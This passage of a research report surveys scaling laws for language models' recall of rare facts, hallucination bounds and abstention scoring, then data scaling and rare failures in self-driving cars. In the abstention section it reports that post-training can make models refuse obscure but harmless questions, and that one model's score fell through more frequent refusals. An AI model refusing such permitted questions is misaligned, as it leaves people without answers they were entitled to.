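| 10% | 33% | 15% |
| 50% | 81% | 61% |
| 90% | 98% | 93% |

In straight-line fits, ten times the parameters adds 22 to 24 points in three of the four model families, and ten times the publications on a topic adds about 8 points. According to the S-shaped curve, a model with ten times the parameters does as well on a topic as the smaller model does on one with about 1,600 times as many publications. Near the top of the curve, halving the remaining error takes about three times the parameters or 32 times the publications.

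The literature column compares different topics, so it does not show what would happen if developers added text on one topic. A topic with ten times as many papers also has more papers for a model to remember, so each paper gets less than ten times as many mentions. The formula therefore probably understates the benefit of repeating the same fact. Smith and colleagues also had no access to the models' training data, so the number of works in OpenAlex is only a stand-in for frequency in that data.

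Citation counts provide a check within topics, because many other texts repeat the title and authors of a frequently cited paper. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models, each tenfold increase in parameters lowered the median by a factor of about 2.2. Larger models therefore recall less-cited papers, though these are still far from obscure.

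The smallest models mostly produced text that only looked like references. Eight of the nine political science references that Llama 3.2 1B gave were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. When larger models make errors, they more often cite a real paper with a wrong detail.

#### How far the curve extends

DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, was the largest model of known size in the study. Its quality score was 0.90 for climate change but only 0.43 for school dropout in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations to a model 20 to 30 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

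DeepSeek V4 Pro's low score on school dropout may have causes other than poor memory. The score is based on only ten references, and with just 32 works in the catalogue, the model had few suitable papers to name. A real paper that is only partly relevant receives half credit. Across all 24 topics, the model's scores had almost no correlation with topic frequency, so the school dropout result exaggerates how much rarity still affects it.

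One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, the service that checked the references. The other four tested it against human reviewers, who agreed with it on 94.4% of ratings. It accepted no fabricated references in that test, and every disagreement was over a real paper that it failed to confirm. If it misses obscure papers more often than famous ones, the study overstates the effect of rarity.

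#### Interference between stored facts

Smith and colleagues attribute the curve to interference between facts. A network represents each concept as a direction in a high-dimensional space. A language model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap, which is called superposition. As a result, recalling one fact also partly activates others.

Two random directions in a space with $N$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$. This overlap acts as background noise, and the model recalls a fact if the fact's signal is stronger than the noise. Frequent mentions strengthen the signal, and additional parameters reduce the noise by providing more dimensions. Rare facts have the weakest signals, so they are the first that a model fails to recall when it is too small.

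The Zipf exponent $a$ determines how many more facts a larger model can recall. If the signal is proportional to frequency, the number of facts above the noise grows as $N^{1/(2a)}$, where $N$ is the number of dimensions. For the exponent of 1.23 measured among scholarly concepts, ten times the dimensions allows about 2.5 times as many facts. But dimensions may grow more slowly than parameters. One estimate, based on network width, is that $N$ grows as $P^{0.4}$, where $P$ is the number of parameters. Ten times the parameters would then allow only about 1.5 times as many facts.

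Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument about SGD has a similar form, but in their account the noise builds up during training, whereas in Smith and colleagues' it occurs during recall. With either kind of noise, an additional parameter would help more with rare facts than with common ones that the model already recalls.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit it but do not rule out other explanations, and that they cannot test its three power-law assumptions separately. They describe their Zipf exponent as strikingly close to Michaud and colleagues' estimate for Pythia, but that estimate is too imprecise for the match to provide much support. Smith and colleagues' exponent also varies, from about 1 in broad fields to between 3 and 4 in narrow ones.

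### How much depends on the number of parameters?

Li tested 201 models on questions chosen to be answerable only from memory, such as the founding year of a minor museum or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. The final test has 1,311 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among 93 models with published weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size alone explains 91% of the variance in accuracy. Accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

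Ten times the parameters adds 7 points in the easiest tier, where most models already score near the maximum, 30 points in the fourth, and only 2 in the seventh and most obscure. Larger models may still learn the rarest facts. In the sixth tier, the gain is also small among models with published weights, at 8 points, yet GPT-5.5 answered 67% of that tier's questions correctly. Its size is not public, but Li's method suggests that it is larger than any of the 93 models.

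Part of the close relationship with size comes from the way Li built the test. Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions into tiers. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if a model with 235 billion parameters answered it and one with 32 billion did not. Li dropped the questions on which a larger model failed and a smaller one succeeded, about 15% of the total, which removed some of the evidence that could have weakened the relationship. However, most of the 93 models were not used in the selection, and they also lie close to the line.

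Both studies examine mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In both, the total number of parameters predicts recall better than the number used for each token, as one would expect if facts are spread over the whole network.

Storage space cannot be the only limit on how many rare facts a model learns. Li cites estimates that a network can store two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and a founding year from the last five centuries takes about nine bits. At that rate, each year would need only a few parameters, and the largest models could store hundreds of billions of founding years. But the lower estimate assumes ideal training. Li also cites an estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. A rare fact appears far fewer than 100 times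 in ordinary web text.

#### Newer models of the same size

Models of a given size have improved rapidly on reasoning tests, but Li finds no clear improvement in factual recall. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. If factual recall had improved as quickly as general ability per parameter, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

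Developers have generally trained newer models of a given size on more text, so this result suggests that the additional text did little to reduce errors on obscure facts when model size stayed the same. However, Li did not include the amount of training data in the analysis, and newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

One of those differences is how often models decline to answer. Li gives no credit for declining, so a model that often declines scores lower than one that has the same knowledge but guesses. Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, which Li attributes mainly to more frequent refusals. Letting a model reason before it answers raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points over 30 pairs of models. The benefit was greatest for moderately obscure facts and vanished in the seventh tier, so reasoning seems to help a model recall facts it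 has stored but not to supply new ones.

### More text for a model of the same size

*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of more training text while keeping model size roughly constant. It compares eight designs of small language model, all with about 125 million parameters. Each design came in two versions, one trained on 10 million words and the other on 100 million, from sources such as children's stories, Wikipedia and transcribed conversation.

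The test measures whether a model can use a rare word. One part takes two correct sentences, such as one about a cat sleeping and one about a boat sailing, and swaps their nouns. The model passes if it gives the correct sentences a higher probability than the altered ones, so guessing would score 50%. Other parts use wrong word endings or mismatched singulars and plurals. Algayres and colleagues generated the sentences with a larger language model and sorted them by how often the tested word occurs in the training text.

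Accuracy fell as words became rarer. On the test of meaning, accuracy after training on 10 million words was 32 percentage points lower for words seen once than for the most common words. After training on 100 million words, the difference was 29 points. With the larger training set, the gap between the best and worst designs was 3.8 times as wide for words seen once as for the most common words.

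Among the rarest words, models trained on the larger corpus did better on words with the same number of occurrences, even though a word that occurs four times in that corpus is about ten times rarer in relative terms than one that occurs four times in the smaller corpus. In the counting model, examples of other words would make no difference. Here the models apparently learned more about language in general from those examples, and so learned more about a rare word's meaning from each sentence containing it. A tenfold larger corpus therefore helps both because a rare word appears more often and because the model learns more from each appearance.

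The advantage has a limit, because more data can worsen results on rare words when model size stays the same. Algayres and colleagues also trained versions of one design that treated every word as a single unit. These models scored above chance on the meaning of words seen once when trained on the smaller corpus, but only at chance when trained on the larger one. The researchers suggest that the model lacked the capacity to retain such words while learning from ten times as much text.

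Models that read text letter by letter did better than those that treated words as units. They scored 82% against 72% overall on the smaller corpus and 86% against 80% on the larger one. Their advantage came from grammar. A model that has learned the ending *-ed* from common verbs can apply it to a verb it has seen once, but the ending does not indicate what the verb means. Similarly, a model can often infer the form of a factual answer, such as a plausible date, from common examples without having any information about its content.

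### The singleton bound on hallucinations

A larger model can recall more of the facts in its training data, but it cannot recall facts that are missing from the data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on the hallucinations, or plausible but false statements, that these missing facts cause.

They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, for which no pattern reveals the answer. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of candidates, and the model may also reply "I don't know". Let $s$ be the singleton rate, the share of training questions that appear exactly once with a real answer. By the Good-Turing argument, $s$ also estimates how often the next question will be about someone the training data do not cover. With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate satisfies

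$$\text{error} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A calibrated model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. For example, among the answers it gives a probability of about 10%, about 10% are correct.

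Suppose that 20% of the birthday questions in the training data are singletons, and each question has 364 wrong answers. For a perfectly calibrated model, the lower bound on the error rate is 19% with a billion examples but only 8% with a million, because the correction for sample size is larger for smaller samples. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can come close to the bound, so the singleton rate is a good estimate of the lowest achievable error under these conditions.

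A predecessor, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) by Kalai and Vempala, proved a similar result for models that generate statements without being given a question. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, write that the result assumes that each document contains one true statement, that possible false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava, in *Innovation* (2026), point out that one version of the bound gives no information once the corpus is large relative to the number of possible unseen statements.

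Real training data violate all of these assumptions to some extent. Documents contain errors as well as facts, and many facts are not arbitrary. For example, a model that has never seen a person's nationality may infer it from their name. The bound concerns facts that a model cannot infer in this way.

More data lowers the bound, but under a Zipf distribution the singleton rate falls only as slowly as the missing mass. Adding parameters does not lower the bound. Smith and colleagues and Li measured gains from model size, which must come from facts that were in the training data but that smaller models had stored too weakly. Once a model recalls everything it has seen, it can get further arbitrary facts only from new text or access to other sources.

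#### Declining to answer

The usual reply to the bound is that a model can decline to answer. A model that stored every answer it had seen and said "I don't know" to all other questions would make no errors on arbitrary facts. It would not contradict the bound, because it would be badly calibrated, saying "I don't know" far more often than the training text does. The bound therefore applies to base models, which are trained only to imitate text, and does not show that a finished product has to hallucinate.

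Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because training and tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for an error or "I don't know", guessing can raise the score but never lower it. In a talk called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala proposes subtracting points for errors, while still giving one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". If the penalty is one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty is nine points, the model should be at least 90% sure before answering.

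#### Can facts seen once be useful?

Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that true discoveries, like hallucinations, are statements absent from the training data. They fine-tuned two language models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and to propose changes to DNA sequences. In the materials task, a singleton was a combination of chemical elements that occurred in only one training example. They varied the share of singletons from 0 to 100% while keeping the number of examples constant, and tested the models on materials that entered a database after the training examples.

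The models found more of the new materials and more of the DNA sequences as the share of singletons increased. A larger share of singletons usually means a more varied training set, so the researchers ran another test in which every set had 10,000 examples of the same 5,000 combinations of elements. The number of discoveries still rose with the share of singletons.

Hallucinations also rose when the test materials came from the same version of the database as the training examples. The theory behind the experiment predicts this trade-off between discoveries and hallucinations. If each plausible new candidate has a 50% chance of being real, a model should average one hallucination per discovery, and if the chance is 80%, one hallucination per four discoveries. Training for three or five passes instead of one removed the link between singletons and discoveries, and the models' calibration worsened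 most for the sets with many singletons.

Materials follow chemical rules, so an example of one combination helps to predict others, while one person's birthday does not help to predict another's. The experiment also does not test the bound for language models trained on general text, because its training sets had only thousands of examples.

### How many errors does abstention remove?

*AA-Omniscience*, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, uses a scoring rule like the one Vempala recommends. Its difficult factual questions cover fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, explains that it penalises wrong guesses in order to measure whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge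 as well as what they know.

When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. The best score on the same version rose to 33 by April 2026 and 44 by September. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

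We can calculate from the published figures how often some leading models were right, wrong or neither. The last column includes partial answers and admissions of ignorance.

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
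| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy comes from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and the figures for GPT-5.5 and the first row for Claude Fable 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* pages from April and September 2026. Between the first and third rows, wrong answers fell by 17 points, while correct answers rose by 13 and abstentions by only 4. Abstention makes a much larger difference in the last two rows, where Gemini 4 Carbon gives about nine points fewer correct answers than Claude Fable 5.1 but only about a fifth as many wrong ones.

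Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the new version, at 4%. A low rate by itself is weak evidence of knowledge, because even a small model can achieve one by declining nearly every question it would get wrong. On the older version in September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

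Larger models are not always better at declining to answer. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about more than 60,000 invented terms and names that do not occur in a text collection of over two trillion tokens, so any description of them is a hallucination. Six widely used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters described the invented things in 7% to 73% of cases. On average, they were wrong 16% of the time when asked directly whether something existed and 33% of the time when asked what it meant. In further tests, larger models and models that reason before answering often had higher rates of failing to abstain than smaller general-purpose models.

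In the same study, models that abstained more on invented things also tended to abstain more on real ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews evidence that the training models receive after they learn to imitate text can lead them to refuse obscure but harmless questions. Such a refusal is still a failure for someone who needs the answer, though usually a less harmful one than a false statement.

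### How much does retrieval help?

Retrieval gives the model a relevant document to read before it answers, either from the training data or from a source the developers never used. A fact then needs to appear in only one document that a search can find, instead of appearing often enough for the model to remember it. Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval for facts that appear far too rarely for a model to recall, and more training data on the subject for facts that appear slightly too rarely.

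Algayres and colleagues tried a simple form of retrieval with their small models. Before each test sentence, they inserted a training sentence that contained the same rare word. Accuracy on the meaning of words seen fewer than eight times rose by about 5 percentage points on average for both corpus sizes, which is small compared with the gap of about 30 points between the rarest and the most common words. The inserted sentence also made the models worse on common words, so a practical system would have to decide when to use it.

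These models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones make much better use of text in their input. Even so, the experiment shows that finding the right text does not guarantee a right answer. The search may also return the wrong document, or the document may contain an error. Still, looking up the references in Smith and colleagues' study takes far fewer resources than memorizing them. OpenAlex can return all 32 works on preventing school dropout in rural areas, while a model would need tens of trillions of parameters, by the study's estimate, to list ten of them reliably from memory.

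## Has more driving data removed the rare failures of self-driving cars?

A language model can look up a fact it has not memorised, but a self-driving car has to respond to a strange situation as it unfolds. Most driving models learn by imitation. Developers record people driving and train a network to predict the path each driver took.

Researchers test such models in two ways. In an open-loop test, they compare the model's planned path with the recorded one. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulation that reacts to it, so an error changes the situation it faces next.

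### Path errors and driving errors

In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained one design of driving model on between 10,000 and 4 million demonstrations (short recordings of human driving). The full collection, ONE-Drive, contains about 30,000 hours. The model uses images from seven cameras and measurements from a laser scanner (lidar) to plan the next six seconds of driving. Several of the researchers work for the car maker Li Auto.

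In an open-loop test on 1,300 demonstrations, the average distance between the planned and recorded paths fell as $n^{-0.188}$, where $n$ is the amount of training data. Doubling the data removes about 12% of the error, and halving the error takes about 40 times as much data. The full 400-fold increase in data removed about two thirds of the error. An average over all scenes mostly reflects how closely the model follows ordinary driving, so this exponent does not measure the tail of traffic situations.

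The closed-loop test used computer reconstructions of 100 scenes and scored the model on safety, comfort, rules, efficiency and navigation. Efficiency and navigation improved steadily with more data. The score for obeying traffic rules rose unevenly. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which requires the model to infer the rules from drivers' paths. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly after somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. They suggest that small improvements in the path stop mattering for safety in most scenes, and that further progress depends more on which scenes the data contain.

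They conclude that closed-loop performance does not follow a power law. The slowdown alone is weak evidence for this, because a power law also produces diminishing gains. With an exponent of 0.188, the first 20-fold increase in data removes 43% of the original error, and the next 20-fold increase removes only another 25%. A safety score that rose as errors fell would also seem to level off. The test used only 100 scenes, so it could not have measured failures that happen once in thousands of scenes.

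#### A plateau on an easy road

Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported a clearer plateau in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). They trained models on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They kept the training and test areas separate, so a model could not do well by memorizing a street.

Their basic model used one camera and planned three seconds ahead. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the error at the end of the path from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or about 2.6%. From a fitted curve, the researchers estimated how much more data further improvements would take:

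| Further reduction in error | Additional driving data |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 hours |
| 3% | about 29,000 hours |
| 5% | about 273,000 hours |

The last figure is about 33 times all the data they had. The curve levels off at about 93% of the error they had already reached, so according to the fit, no amount of data could reduce this model's error by more than about 7%. Even these forecasts may be optimistic. A curve fitted to the results up to 2,048 hours predicted that the model would reach an error of 0.912 metres after 4,793 hours, but it took 8,192 hours.

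Much of this limit came from the size of the network. A model with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million reached the same error with only about 3,000 hours of data. For lane changes, it needed 78% less data than the smaller model. A forecast of how much data a system needs therefore applies only to that system's design, and a floor in the fitted curve does not prove that traffic cannot be predicted any better.

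In the closed-loop test, the models drove on two simulated highways with little traffic. The average distance they drove before leaving the drivable area increased with training data up to 256 hours, then stayed at about one kilometre. Neither a larger planning network nor altered training images removed the plateau.

The model failed often, leaving the road once per kilometre, even though keeping in lane was the most common action in the training data, at 91.8%. Naumann and colleagues attribute part of the problem to covariate shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those in use. A competent driver seldom lets the car drift towards the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A small steering error takes the model into a position that is rare in its training data, where it makes a larger error. Thousands more hours of competent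 driving add few examples of that position, even though the road is ordinary.

#### Waymo's results

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports steadier progress in closed-loop tests. Researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo used 447,000 hours of driving by its human safety drivers to train 84 models, which ranged from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters. They trained the models to predict the movements of eight road users over the next 11 seconds.

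Each model then drove an assigned route for 30 seconds at a time among simulated road users, in scenes chosen to be varied and interesting. A run counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as training computation increased, roughly following a power law with a constant added.

The researchers increased data and model size together, so this result does not show the effect of more data alone. They estimate that the best way to use ten times the computation is to train a model with about 4.3 times the parameters on about 2.8 times as many examples. The failure count also includes both collisions and excessive caution, so we cannot tell from a falling total how much safer the models became.

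The models received the positions of road users, a map and the state of the traffic lights, all extracted from sensor data. A fallen tree that the perception system failed to detect would not appear in that input. The test therefore leaves out missed detections, one of the main ways an unusual scene can cause a car to fail.

Baniodeh and colleagues caution that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish a power law for closed-loop failures. They suspect that the constant in their fits comes mainly from the limited data set, overlapping examples and the simplified input. They found that, for the same amount of computation, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model. One explanation they offer is that driving models need more examples to capture less common manoeuvres.

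Recordings of other road users could supply some of those examples. In another experiment, ten miles of observing other road users were about as useful as two to three miles of recorded driving by the test car's own driver. But all the recordings came from Waymo's cars, so footage from other sources might be less useful.

#### Noticing the wrong vehicles

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, 2026) studied how the internals of driving models change with more training data. They trained an imitation model on up to about 80,000 nine-second scenes. Its collisions and other errors fell as the number of scenes grew, but the curve flattened after about 20,000.

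They then trained simple classifiers called linear probes to read the future positions of nearby vehicles from the model's internal activity. If a probe can predict where a vehicle will be, the model has represented some of the information needed to avoid it. With more data, the model got better at filtering out distant vehicles, but it still did not distinguish well between nearby vehicles that were coming closer and those moving away.

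In runs that ended in a collision, information about the other vehicle became prominent only in the last second or so. These runs are a biased sample, since a model that detects a vehicle in time usually avoids it. The finding therefore explains how the remaining collisions happen, but not how often the model detects danger too late.

Another test removed the surrounding vehicles from the simulation, which ought to make driving easier. Instead, the model's car left the road more often and made less progress towards its goal. Performance dropped less for models trained on more data, but it still dropped. The models had apparently learned to rely on other traffic in ways that worked only because nearly every training scene contained some.

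Jeon and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model on the results of its own driving in simulation. It collided much less often than the imitation model, even though it used at most 10,000 recorded scenes. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the number of recorded scenes is a poor measure of how much a driving model has been able to learn. A model that drives during training can learn from the consequences of its own mistakes, which recordings of competent drivers don't show.

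### Adding examples of two weak scene types

Zheng and colleagues also changed the mix of training data while keeping the total at 2 million demonstrations. They had sorted the data into 23 types of scene and picked two where the model did badly. Judging by the labels, one is changing lanes near a side road and the other is joining a highway from a side road.

| Type of scene | Training examples | Average path error | Change in error |
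|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change near a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 | |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 | −10% |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 | −33% |
| Joining a highway | 643 | 0.786 | |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 | −17% |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 | −25% |

Zheng and colleagues call these increases doublings and quadruplings, but the first increase was 45% for one type and 131% for the other. (They also report the last reduction as 22.8%, although their error figures give 24.6%.) When the increases are adjusted to an exact doubling, the reductions are between 13% and 17%, compared with the 12% that the fitted law gives for doubling all the data.

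The error on these scenes fell only slightly faster for each doubling of the relevant examples than the average error did for each doubling of the whole dataset. But adding just 842 examples of joining a highway reduced the error on that type of scene by 17%, while reducing the average error by 17% with random data would take about 3.4 million additional demonstrations, according to the fitted law.

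This comparison is rough because the law describes the average over all scenes, and the error on these two types may respond differently to more random data. The researchers also chose types on which the model was weak, where there was more room for improvement. They don't report the error on the other 21 types, which lost examples to the added ones. The effect on those types was probably small, since even the largest change replaced less than 1% of the data.

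These types are uncommon but not in the far tail. The rarer one made up about one in 3,100 demonstrations, and engineers already had a name for it. The experiment shows that a few hundred examples can help with a known weakness, but it does not show how to find unknown weaknesses.

#### Scenes absent from the training data

In a further experiment, Zheng and colleagues removed two other types of scene from training altogether: steering around an obstacle at highway speed and waiting in a queue to turn. They trained models on 50,000, 700,000 and 2 million demonstrations of the remaining 21 types.

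With 50,000 demonstrations, the model made larger path errors on the scene types missing from its training data than on similar scenes it had trained on. The gap narrowed quickly with more data. With 2 million demonstrations, the model did better on the highway obstacle than on some comparable types it had trained on. It had presumably combined two skills it learned separately, highway driving and steering around obstacles at low speed.

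Zhou and colleagues found similar composition in their experiments with digits. But the driving test was open-loop and covered only two types, both made of familiar parts. It did not measure how a model would react to an object or signal absent from its data.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), argue that dangerous events are hard to learn from simply because they are rare, whether or not their distribution has a heavy tail. They consider a network for which a small fraction $p$ of the training examples are safety-critical and carry nearly all the information about how to drive more safely. The rest are ordinary, and the changes they make to the network's parameters average out to zero.

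As in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument, the ordinary examples still add noise to the network's estimate of the best direction in which to change its parameters. If the estimate ignored them, its average would be the same and its variance would be lower. Liu and Feng prove that when both groups produce changes of similar size,

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{all examples}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\,\operatorname{Var}_{\text{critical examples only}}.$$

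If one example in a million is critical, ordinary training has at least a million times the variance, so it would need a million times as many examples to estimate the direction equally well. The variance is inversely proportional to $p$, the probability of a critical event. Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth with rarity because they define rarity as the number of powers of ten in $1/p$.

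The assumption that rare and ordinary examples change the network by similar amounts is most plausible at the start of training. Once the network handles ordinary driving well, ordinary examples usually change it much less, and the disadvantage of rare examples shrinks. The disadvantage persists where ordinary examples allow several correct actions.

#### Why a safer car teaches less per mile

The events from which a system learns to drive safely become rarer as it improves. The 2022 preprint of Liu and Feng's article gives rates from which we can calculate how far a car must drive to produce 100 events for developers to study.

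| Event | Approximate rate | Miles for 100 events |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement of a leading test car, California, 2021 | 1 per 50,000 miles | 5 million |
| Crash of an average US driver | 1 per 530,000 miles | 53 million |
| Fatal crash at the level of human drivers | 1 per 100 million miles | 10 billion |

Suppose developers always need 100 failures to find improvements that halve the failure rate. Each halving then takes twice as many miles as the one before. Ten halvings cut the failure rate to about a thousandth and take, in total, about a thousand times as many miles as the first halving alone.

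According to the preprint, training needs near misses as well as crashes, because a model has to learn what avoided a crash and what failed to. Near misses are more common than crashes, so including them reduces the shortage of useful examples. However, someone still has to decide what counts as a near miss, and a danger that the car never detected may leave no obvious trace in its log.

Liu and Feng think better generalisation could also help, and note that people learn to drive in less than a hundred hours. This comparison slightly overstates how quickly people learn, since learner drivers have already spent many years watching how objects and people move. But it still shows that a driver can be capable without having practised every dangerous situation.

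The claim that the shape of the tail is not essential holds for the problem analysed, learning from events of a given rarity. But the shape matters a great deal for how much a car improves when developers repair the failures they find. In Koopman's example, testing and repair fixed the car with a short list of surprises but hardly improved the one with a very long list.

### Do surprises on the road have a heavy tail?

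Nobody appears to have measured a Zipf exponent for traffic surprises that developers could use to determine which of these two cars they have. The driving data sets are lopsided. In NVIDIA's data, lane keeping makes up 91.8% of the actions, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. But these figures cover only common actions, and the tail of rare events could be either light or heavy.

The most detailed measurements concern extreme movements. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, studied how far a vehicle's acceleration departs from what a neural network predicted a moment earlier. They measured each departure in units of its predicted standard deviation and fitted the chance of exceeding a level $x$ with the formula

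$$P(x) = \left(1+\frac{x}{s}\right)^{-b},$$

where $s$ sets the scale and a smaller $b$ means a heavier tail. The formula fits data from human-driven and automated vehicles in the United States, Europe and China well. A bell curve underestimates departures of more than five standard deviations by a factor of about 71,000 on average.

Sudden movements are therefore far more common than a bell curve implies, and a simulator built on a bell curve will produce too few dangerous moments. The exact factor is less certain. If it is relative to the standard bell curve, about 4% of departures would exceed five standard deviations. That is about the largest share mathematically possible when the standard deviations are right, so the network probably predicted standard deviations that were too small for at least some of the data.

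The weight of the tail also varies widely between data sets. The fitted $b$ is about 1.2 for one collection of automated-car data, 4.3 for Waymo's, and 67 for human drivers at one set of intersections. When $b$ is 67, with the scale from the same fit, the curve is almost exponential over the range anyone is likely to observe. These differences are hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' claim that all these data have nearly the same tail.

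These measurements describe extreme values of quantities such as acceleration, rather than rare kinds of situation. A mattress on the road, a police officer waving cars through a red light and a horse in the fast lane are all different kinds of situation that need not involve extreme acceleration. The formula gives no estimate of how many such kinds there are or how their probabilities decline.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) presents a method for checking whether a catalogue of highway situations is complete. The method treats categories of situation like the different cards in a set that a collector tries to complete by buying random packets. It calculates how many recorded situations a data set needs to include every category above a given frequency, with a chosen level of confidence.

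Such a calculation can show that a catalogue probably contains every category that occurs more than once in 10,000 recordings, but it doesn't measure the total probability of the rarer categories, which determines how often a car will still encounter something unexpected. A company could estimate that total by sorting a log of its cars' failures by the repair each one needs and applying the singleton estimate. Until someone publishes such a count, the heavy tail of driving surprises is a plausible assumption supported by engineers' experience.

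### What road tests have shown

Public road tests provide a rougher measure of progress. Companies testing cars in California have reported their disengagements, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes an analysis by Banerjee and co-authors covering three years. The analysis found that disengagements per mile fell as the companies drove more, but were still above the manufacturers' targets after millions of miles. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) cites later work that modelled individual vehicles and found that reliability was improving for some manufacturers.

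These trends do not isolate the effect of data, because engineers also rewrote software, replaced sensors and corrected individual faults while the miles accumulated. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of dangerous failures. The car may hand over control because it detects a fault, or the test driver may take over out of caution, and many disengagements would not have led to a crash. A company can also lower its disengagement rate by driving on easier roads, or raise it by moving to a city centre where it learns more.

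#### Waymo's crashes and its unusual failures

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so crashes are a more useful measure for them than disengagements. Waymo reports a rate of injury crashes well below that of human drivers. But it sells rides and needs permission to operate, so it has an interest in choosing a group of human drivers that makes the comparison favorable. A car with a low crash rate can also still mishandle particular situations repeatedly.

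Comparisons of crash rates omit failures that can be dangerous without causing a crash, such as the difficulty with school buses that Koopman describes. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, and one that blocks a fire engine may not touch another vehicle.

In July 2026, US regulators denied in a letter that emergency scenes are rare. Whether they are rare depends partly on how many miles are driven. If a car came across one every 20,000 miles, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet one every two years, while a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would meet 100 a week.

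On these assumptions, a fleet collects plenty of examples within a few months, so a shortage of data no longer explains why its cars keep failing. The cars may be unable to recognise the scene, the training may not reward the right response, or the scenes may differ so much that each is almost a new kind. More miles would help only in the last case, and the improvement would be slow.

Reports of failures should also be compared with the distance driven. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and fails once per million miles, which gives 100 failures. If it drives 300 million miles the next year at half the failure rate, it will have 150 failures, even though the cars have become safer per mile. The total matters to a city that has to deal with the incidents, but only the rate can show whether the system is learning, and only if the roads and conditions stay comparable.

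### Would 10 billion miles be enough?

In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claimed that safe unsupervised self-driving requires about 10 billion miles of driving data. That requirement would favour Tesla, which collects data from its customers' cars and can accumulate miles much faster than a company that runs only its own robotaxis.

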